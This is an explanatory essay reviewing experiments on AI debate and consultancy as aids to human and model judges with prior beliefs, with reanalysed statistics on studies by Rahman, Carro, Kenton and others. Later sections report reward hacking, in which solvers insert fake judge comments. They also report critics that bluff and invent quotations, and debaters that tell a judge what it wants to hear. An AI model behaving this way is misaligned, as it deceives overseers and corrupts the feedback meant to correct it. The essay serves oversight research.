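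| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges finished ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15 points among mainstream judges and just under five among sceptical ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. (One caption in the paper marks it as highly significant, but the text gives a p-value of 0.2, which fits the number of sessions much better.)

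The direct test doesn't establish that debate helps people with mainstream views more than it helps sceptics. Like the claim at issue in 1972, this is a claim about a difference between differences. The odds ratio for the interaction was 1.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The interval includes 1, which would mean that debate's advantage was the same in both groups.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so any difference between them came from consultancy. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges switched to the consultant's answer 61 per cent of the time and sceptical judges 39 per cent. General distrust of the consultant can't fully explain this, because sceptics who started with a wrong answer switched to a correct consultant's answer 72 per cent of the time, almost as often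 as mainstream judges did.

The judges' views on the pandemic also affected their accuracy less than one might expect. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right only two to four percentage points more often than sceptical ones. Distrusting vaccines doesn't help a judge decide whether men produce more antibodies than women, another of the claims, and sceptics should readily accept that homemade masks work badly. A leaning that helps with one claim can hurt with another, so overall accuracy can't show how strongly the leaning influenced the verdicts. To measure that, the researchers would have to sort the claims by which view of the pandemic they fit, then check whether debate made sceptics less likely to accept the claims that fit theirs.

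The way the researchers chose the debate judges is a more serious weakness. All 68 judges did consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Based on their first answers, these judges knew little more about the claims than the full group, but people chosen for careful reasoning should get more out of any set of arguments. They had also had practice from the consultancy sessions. Comparing the 51 judges' debate sessions with their own consultancy sessions would have controlled for the selection, but not for the practice.

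### Judges who were wrong about science and technology

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each participant judge only once. They also designed their questions so that a general belief would point towards a particular answer. For each of ten developments, they wrote one true general statement and one false one, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They classed participants who chose the true statement as grounded judges and those who chose the false one as erroneous judges.

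The participants then answered a narrower question. In the aircraft example, they had to say whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported exploratory research into them. Someone who thinks no such aircraft exist will tend to choose the research answer, since there would have been nothing to ban. Participants' general beliefs matched their specific answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated.

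Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the narrower question, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each had to argue consistently from one of the general statements. In the aircraft debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants in the debate condition only read the exchange, much as the students in 1972 only listened, while those in the consultancy condition could question the model.

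These beliefs reflected a lack of knowledge more than prejudice. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and people's average confidence in their first answers was about 58 out of 100. Someone who has never heard of Concorde may give up a belief about supersonic aircraft much more easily than a belief about vaccines.

Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them, which matters for a few topics. For instance, they counted it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but that depends on what counts as an organ. A judge they classed as erroneous may just have had a stricter standard.

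### Comparing debate with consultancy directly

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant improvement. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, which was not a significant change. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. But these two results don't show that the groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges.

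The percentages correspond to whole numbers of people, so the test can be done from them. After the debate 53 of 92 people were right, and after consultancy 39 of 80 were. The gap is nine percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 24. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

Debate looks better when the groups are compared by how much they changed. The gap is then 19 points, which chance would produce only about one time in thirty. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct. Some of these were probably unlucky guesses that people might have revised on a second attempt anyway.

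Two further conditions in the same project tested group discussion, but people in them first read a debate and answered alone. Adding them gives 324 debate judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, an improvement far too large to attribute to chance. They started within three percentage points of the consultancy group, which makes the comparison fairer, and finished ten points ahead of it. However, the consultancy group contains only 80 people, so chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in nine. Carro and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate experiments with different rates of pay, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

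Debate probably beats consultancy with these judges, though by less than the published before-and-after figures suggest. Rahman and colleagues found a ten-point advantage, and so did Michael and colleagues, whose judges had almost no prior opinion. The tasks were very different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that debate has a larger advantage when judges have a prior belief to overcome.

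### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

Judges can become more accurate by correcting wrong answers or by keeping right ones. The table shows these separately, using percentages calculated from the two papers' figures. For Carro and colleagues, it includes only the 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges.

| Judges | Right answers abandoned, debate | Right answers abandoned, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy |
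|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 13% | 36% | 43% | 42% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 17% | 25% | 46% | 49% |
| Science and technology | 11% | 44% | 35% | 41% |

In both experiments, debate's entire advantage over consultancy came from people keeping answers that were already right. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it no more often after debate than after consultancy, and slightly less often in two of the three rows.

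Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24 per cent of the COVID-19 debates and 38 per cent of the consultancies. If bias means sticking to one's first answer, judges were more biased in the debates, which complicates the idea that debate counteracts bias. They were more accurate after debate because the answers they changed were mostly wrong. In the consultancies, they gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

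In consultancy, whether judges corrected a wrong answer also depended on which answer the consultant happened to be arguing for. Mainstream judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it 78 per cent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and 9 per cent of the time when the consultant agreed with them. In a debate, judges always hear arguments for both answers, and mainstream judges who started with the wrong one corrected it 43 per cent of the time, about halfway between the two consultancy figures.

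Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 9 per cent of the time when the consultant supported it and 61 per cent of the time when the consultant opposed it. In debates, they abandoned it 13 per cent of the time, far below the 35 per cent midpoint of those two rates. For these judges, one debater's defence of the right answer was nearly enough to cancel the other's attack.

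The most obvious test of whether debate can overcome a prior belief is whether it corrects people who are confident and wrong. Rahman and colleagues looked separately at judges whose initial confidence was 70 or more. Those who started with a wrong answer corrected it 33 per cent of the time after debate and 42 per cent after consultancy. The difference was not significant, but it gives no evidence that debate is especially good at correcting confident mistakes.

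Debate improved the quality of people's confidence more. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reported 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25. Scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy they worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so after questioning a consultant, judges' confidence was a worse guide than a constant 50 per cent.

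Carro and colleagues similarly found that consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. After a debate, confident answers were at least more likely to be right. Among everyone who read a debate alone or before a group discussion, answers with a confidence of 75 or more were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all answers.

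### Whether the general belief lost its influence

The findings above don't quite answer the 1972 question of whether the form of presentation changes how much a prior belief affects the verdict, but Carro and colleagues' design allows a rough answer. A grounded general belief favours the right answer to the specific question and an erroneous one favours the wrong answer, so the gap in accuracy between the two groups of judges shows how much the general belief matters. The table gives this gap for each condition before and after the debate or consultancy. Both measurements precede any group discussion.

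| Condition | Grounded judges correct | Erroneous judges correct | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 60% → 58% | 38% → 34% | 23 points | 24 points |
| Debate | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 42 points | 26 points |
| Debate, then a different question | 73% → 71% | 31% → 48% | 42 points | 23 points |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 66% → 73% | 30% → 48% | 36 points | 25 points |
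| Debate, before discussion with two models | 65% → 67% | 33% → 40% | 32 points | 27 points |

The gap shrank in all four debate conditions and stayed about the same in consultancy. That pattern alone resembles the 1972 result, but the final gap was between 23 and 27 points in every condition, including consultancy. The equivalent here of the tavern experiment's $D$ is the final gap under consultancy minus the final gap under debate. For the main debate condition, it is about −2 points, with a typical chance error of about 15 points.

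Which comparison is fairer depends on why the consultancy group started with such a small gap. The group had only 32 erroneous judges, who happened to know more of the answers than erroneous judges elsewhere. If that was chance, it is reasonable to compare the changes in the gap, which shrank by 17 points more with debate than with consultancy. But the chance error on that figure is about 18 points, so the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

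Erroneous judges improved after a debate, but from a low starting point. In every condition, they were still right slightly less than half the time, even though they had read a clear statement of the right answer.

The condition with a different question tested whether people had learned something general. After reading the debate about the supersonic flight ban, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the new question was 58 per cent, which was not significantly better than guessing. People who answered the original question again were about as accurate, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the true difference between the two debate conditions could plausibly be 13 points or more in either direction.

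Neither study included a neutral presenter, but Carro and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Li Shi and colleagues that comes closer. People looked into controversial issues through either a debate between several characters generated by a language model or a more conventional display of retrieved information. The debate did not change people's beliefs more than the conventional display, but it seemed to offer some protection to people strongly prone to confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes).

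### Votes and group discussion

A court can also deal with one person's bias by having several people decide. Carro and colleagues first tested this by combining the individual answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy was 45.8 per cent before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it, the highest in any of the human experiments.

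A gain of 19 points looks much better than the 13 points that the members of these groups gained individually, but the difference is mostly arithmetic. If three judges decide independently and each has a probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The majority's accuracy is higher than individual accuracy, $p$, when $p$ is above one half and lower when $p$ is below it. If individual accuracy rises from 46 per cent before the debate to 59 per cent afterwards, the majority's accuracy rises from 44 to 63 per cent, so voting exaggerates the improvement.

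For the same reason, voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. Groups with a majority of grounded judges reached 83 per cent after the debate, while those with a majority of erroneous judges reached only 42 per cent. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues suggest diverse juries as a defence against *judge hacking*, in which an AI debater wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors. The voting results suggest that the jury would need diverse beliefs about the question, which is hard to arrange when nobody yet knows the answer.

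Discussion didn't improve accuracy much either. In one condition, small groups of people talked online for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, although average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person exchanged messages with two language models, one assigned to each answer, without knowing that they were language models. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not significant, and confidence again rose by five points.

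### Beliefs about the model rather than the topic

Someone checking an AI system's work may have a strong opinion about the system even if they have none about the question. If the system is usually right, it is natural to assume it is right this time too. Psychologists call the tendency to trust machine-generated answers too much *automation bias*. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of people in this position.

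In the first, each participant answered four questions, and half the participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. The model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four questions, so anyone who copied it would have scored 75 per cent. Participants averaged 71 per cent, which was significantly worse. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent. Only the group that hadn't read the arguments scored significantly below the model.

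People who had read both arguments followed the model less. But the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, so to do better than copying it, they had to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Few people can do this on questions about evidence law or the grammar of Lojban. The readers also had worse Brier scores than the people who hadn't seen the arguments.

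Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer this time. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

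Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many of the successful participants just answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

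In the second study, participants received long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

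## Language models as judges of debates

Training an AI system through debate would take far more verdicts than people could give, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Model judges are also useful for studying how prior beliefs affect verdicts. Thibaut, Walker and Lind had to compare different groups of students, but a researcher can give one model a true belief in one session and a false belief in the next, while keeping everything else about the judge the same.

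### Beliefs set by a prompt

Carro and colleagues put their hundred questions about science and technology to eight language models as well as to people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were again the debaters. In some experiments, the researchers wrote a general belief into the judge's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. For example, they told a grounded judge that people have built supersonic aircraft and an erroneous judge that no one has. Each judge answered a narrower question before and after the debate.

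The table gives the share of right answers for three of the judges. The gap between grounded and erroneous judges shows how much the assigned belief matters. (The grounded figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro follow from those models' overall accuracy, if the two groups were the same size.)

| Judge and condition | Grounded judges correct | Erroneous judges correct | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
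| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 81 points | 54 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 points | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 70 points | 94 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 points | 80 points |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given, while consultancy moved it away from that belief. The equivalent of the tavern experiment's $D$, the final gap under consultancy minus the final gap under debate, is about −31 points. The 1972 result was positive, so the effect for this judge was in the opposite direction.

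After debate, there were four more right answers among 198 grounded verdicts and ten fewer among 198 erroneous ones. This shift was small, but it recurred when Carro and colleagues used a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Before the panel members conferred, debate had raised accuracy among grounded judges from 91 to 97 per cent and lowered it among erroneous judges from 11 to 4 per cent.

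Consultancy weakened the influence of the judge's assigned belief but did not improve overall accuracy, which went from 51.5 to 48 per cent, a change that was not significant. Half the consultants argued against the assigned belief, whether it was true or false. If the whole change in judges' answers came from those sessions, consultants talked judges out of a true belief about 34 per cent of the time and out of a false one about 20 per cent of the time. A judge that gives in to one-sided pressure will look less biased by this measure but will also be easier to mislead.

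Other models responded differently. Debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's erroneous judges, although four in five still chose the wrong answer. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose significantly, from 54 to 61 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Grounded judges improved in all five of these models, and erroneous judges improved in three. Carro and colleagues ran consultancy only with Claude Sonnet 4, so $D$ cannot be calculated for the other models.

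### Whether a prompted belief is a leaning

When Claude Sonnet 4 had no assigned belief, it answered about 85 per cent of the questions correctly before reading any debate. With a false belief in its prompt, it answered 13 per cent correctly. The model seems to have been role-playing the belief more than judging with a bias. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist has usually never heard of Concorde, but the model had the information and still gave the wrong answer. Its answers also matched the assigned belief about 89 per cent of the time, whereas people's answers matched their real beliefs 67 per cent of the time.

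Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They accept that the models may have treated these instructions as conflicting, and that some of the results may reflect how each model resolved the conflict.

Acting could also explain why debate strengthened the assigned belief in two of the models. The debaters had to argue from the general statements, so each debate showed which answer went with which belief. A model trying to stay in character but unsure which answer its character would give could find out from the debate. GPT-5.2's results look much like this, since after the debate it gave the answer that fitted its prompt in about 97 per cent of cases. But a judge with a real leaning might produce the same pattern by accepting whatever evidence supported that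 leaning, as people often do.

A simple check would be to ask the model, after its verdict, to drop the assigned perspective and answer for itself. If it gave the right answer straight away, it had only been acting out the false belief. Another check would be to copy the 1972 priming more closely, by giving the model a series of past cases that mostly point to the same verdict and no instruction about what to believe, so that any leaning would come from the cases.

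Carro and colleagues tried another method on three small open models, whose internal workings researchers can alter. The method, *persona capping*, identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a belief and limits how far the activity can move along it. It was most effective when combined with the belief prompt and a description of a fictional person, with answers matching the intended belief 79 per cent of the time. Whichever method they used, debate did not significantly improve any of the three models. The methods that relied on capping did not make erroneous judges more open to correction. Those judges changed little, and the losses were mainly among grounded judges.

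### Judges with no assigned belief

Leaving out the belief removes the need for role-play, but most of these models then had too much knowledge for debate to add much. The table shows the results for six of them.

| Judge with no assigned belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
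| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from nearly 75 per cent to no better than chance. Accuracy also fell in the other two small models, though not significantly. With consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 84 to 77 per cent.

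A judge that already knows the answer has little to gain from a debate and could be misled by the debater arguing skilfully for the wrong side. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. This fits the earlier experiments in which the stories were hidden from the model judges, whose accuracy started near chance and improved a lot with debate.

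The results also tentatively suggest that debate helps only when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma may have been too weak to follow it. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they improved even though they presumably knew the least about the topics. People and small models may find different things hard.

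Carro and colleagues chose eight judges that were all weaker than the debaters, as they would be if debate were used to supervise systems more capable than the judges. All eight are also weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't show how a current frontier model would judge. A better judge paired with a better debater might behave quite differently.

### Personas modelled on real judges

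In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues gave each GPT-4o judge a persona based on one of the study's human participants. The persona included the participant's age, gender, education, type of neighbourhood, politics, and views on the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks. The judges then assessed claims about the disease.

With debate, the persona judges were right 77.3 per cent of the time when the debaters knew nothing about the persona and 78.5 per cent when they knew about it. Human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7 per cent. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by 19 percentage points in Qwen's case.

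Surprisingly, giving GPT-4o a persona made it more accurate even though half the personas held sceptical views, whereas false beliefs sharply reduced the accuracy of Carro's judges. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this contrast, because a false general belief pointed to the wrong answer in Carro's experiment but often had no bearing on the COVID-19 claims. As with the human judges, we can't tell from overall accuracy whether debate made a false belief less influential.

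Telling the debaters about the persona made surprisingly little difference, given the worry that an AI system might tailor its arguments to a judge's prejudices. But both debaters had the information, so any advantage from tailoring may have cancelled out.

To test how well the personas imitated people, Rahman and colleagues had the models judge the same sessions as the people they were modelled on and measured how often their judgments agreed. In consultancy, adding the persona raised agreement from 52 to 65 per cent. In debate, agreement was 68 per cent without the persona and 66 per cent with it.

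Two accurate judges will often agree just because both are right. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$ and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

At the accuracies above, people and persona judges would agree about 61 per cent of the time if their judgements were unrelated, and people and GPT-4o without a persona would agree about 58 per cent of the time. The models may have been slightly more or less accurate on the sessions in the agreement test. In debates, the persona judges agreed with their human counterparts only about five percentage points more often than unrelated judgements would produce, and the plain model about ten points more often. This is a weak basis for using a persona to predict how a biased person would judge a debate.

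### Debaters with a side of their own

Models may also have views about the positions they defend. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether these views affect who wins. They used subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models each question several times in different wordings. They kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge.

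All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they agreed with. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model without knowing that model's view, it tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own view takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt how well the comparison with people holds.

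A simpler explanation is that the judge already leaned towards one answer. Haiku usually chose the same answer to a question regardless of who was debating or how they argued. Its verdicts on a question agreed about 85 per cent of the time across debates, compared with 78 per cent across consultancies. If the debaters tended to share Haiku's views, as is likely for models with similar training, a debater arguing for its own view would usually be arguing for Haiku's too, and could win with the weaker argument. The lower agreement across consultancies also fits Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour, since in both experiments a lone speaker moved the judge away from its starting position more than a debate did.

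Before some debates, the researchers told the models about a judge whose values conflicted with the models' views and let them choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when they weren't given the description. So even without any training in debate, these models were inclined to argue for what a judge wanted to hear.

The same study compared two ways of taking turns. In *simultaneous* debate, both speakers write each round without seeing the other's latest statement. In *sequential* debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's statement before replying. The second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The exception was the pairing of OpenAI's o3, the strongest debater, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest.

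This resembles the recency effect in the tavern experiment but may have a different cause. The student who read the second block of facts didn't respond to the first block, so only the order could have helped that side. In a sequential debate with three turns each, the second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's turns, while the first can answer only two. Insko's mock-jury experiment is a closer comparison, because going last helped a side only when that side alone had answered its opponent.

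To isolate the effect of order on model judges, researchers would need to show them the same simultaneous debate in both orders and count how often the verdict changed. Carro and colleagues swapped the order in their simultaneous debates, but averaged over the two versions to cancel any bias. Courts can't take this sensible precaution, because a jury can't hear the same trial twice in different orders.

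### The skill gap that debate needs

Elasky and colleagues studied what distinguishes judges that benefit from debate from those that don't. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model served as both proposer and critic, and the weaker one as judge. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

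In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the two models were about equally good at this, so the critic could add little. The critic was the stronger model and was better at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that advantage alone isn't enough to improve the judge.

The judges also differed in how they used the critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the three successful pairs almost always had. In one of the other pairs, the judge did so 67 to 82 per cent of the time when only the proposer argued, but 16 to 31 per cent of the time when a critic also took part. With the critic present, it summarised the disagreement instead of testing each side's claims.

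A weak critic and an unquestioning judge always occurred together, so the five pairs can't show which matters more. It makes sense that both would matter, though, because a judge has nothing to learn from a weak critic, and a judge that doesn't check what the critic says can't tell a good objection from a merely confident one.

The 1972 experiment had no group primed to expect innocence, so it could not show whether adversarial presentation corrects bias in both directions. Most of the model judges that improved had been too ready to accept the proposer's answer, and the critic mainly led them to reject wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had instead rejected too many right answers, and the largest change in its verdicts was towards accepting them. Debate therefore corrected leanings in both directions, which a general shift towards leniency or severity could not have done. But these critics were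 free to agree with the proposer and knew more than the judge, so the improvement may have come from good advice rather than from opposition.

### Training debaters against a judge

All these experiments used existing debaters and did not train them. Debate was originally meant to train the debaters, and training changes the problem because a system rewarded for winning will learn whatever wins. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns more reward by exploiting a flaw in its scoring than by doing the task.

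Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, but accepts 95 per cent of answers, right or wrong, that end with a note claiming that an examiner has checked them. If one answer in a thousand contains such a note, the flaw hardly affects the judge's measured accuracy. But training will reinforce the note, because on a problem the system can't solve, adding it raises the chance of a reward from 20 to 95 per cent. Before long every answer contains the note, and the verdicts no longer depend on whether the answer is right.

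A critic could make the note worthless by pointing out that nobody has checked anything. But the critic is also learning to win, so if this judge also tends to reject answers after long, confident attacks, the critic will learn to write such attacks on correct answers. Debate therefore reduces reward hacking only if the critic can expose the proposer's tricks more easily than it can find tricks of its own.

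Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the ordinary setup, the solver's reward was the judge's approval rate. In the debate setup, the same model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

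Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

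The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without. A system trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45 \text{ per cent}$$

of the difference. The stability is more useful than the two extra points. Someone who trains a system on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop in time.

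These benefits depended on keeping the critic brief. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, it learned to object to nearly everything, because it gained nothing by agreeing.

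Rebuttal mattered more here than in most experiments with untrained debaters. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy, but it added nothing with the standard judge. Perhaps rebuttal helps little until the opponent has learned to mislead.

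Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a similar design. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking grew worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the problems were easier. The starting model could already solve most of them, and Wells and colleagues had shortened its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Neither group has tested this explanation by swapping the problems. Arnesen and colleagues, whose trained debaters had made judges more accurate, had judges choose between two given answers and did not examine the effects of prolonged training against one judge.

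None of these judges had a researcher-assigned belief about the topic, and the flaws that the debaters exploited mostly concerned style, such as length and a confident tone. Another result suggests how a stubborn judge might affect training. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the right answers and rewarded it for persuading the judge of them. It learned slowly, whereas a critic trained only to recognise wrong solutions learned quickly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too erratic. If a judge gives the same verdict whatever the critic writes, as in the worst case of Irving and colleagues' formal game, a true objection gets no more reward than a false one, so training can't teach the critic to prefer true objections.

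### Juries of models

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) propose juries, on theoretical grounds, as a defence against judge hacking. Carro and colleagues also tested such juries, using panels of three or seven models with assigned beliefs.

Votes by copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave no significant improvement, and seven judges did no better than three. The make-up of the panels explains this, as it did for the groups of people. Grounded judges outnumbered erroneous ones by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. The table shows how often the majority would be right if grounded judges were right 93 per cent of the time, erroneous judges were right 8 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent.

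| Panel size | Majority grounded | Majority erroneous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 88% | 14% | 51% |
| Seven judges | 80% | 23% | 52% |

The actual panels reached 54 per cent with three judges and 56 per cent with seven.

Discussion put pressure on judges to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to agree, 54 per cent of minority judges gave way. Accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent even in panels with a grounded majority, which should have gained from this. Carro and colleagues report that minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, and suggest that false positions may be more persuasive. In the three-judge panels, however, the difference was not significant once they controlled for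 the judges' confidence.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in panels of seven that mixed different models, but slightly lowered it in panels of identical judges. The judges in the mixed panels also had different fictional personalities, so the gain may have come from the personalities, the models or both. Mixing models might help because they contain different knowledge, or because a belief assigned in the prompt influences some models more than others. If the second explanation is right, the benefit might disappear in a panel whose members sincerely held the same false belief.

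Voudouris and colleagues are mainly concerned with the worst case, in which a debater searches for whatever will mislead the jury. Carro's debaters had fixed positions and were not trained against the panel, so they could not learn which arguments would persuade four of the seven judges.
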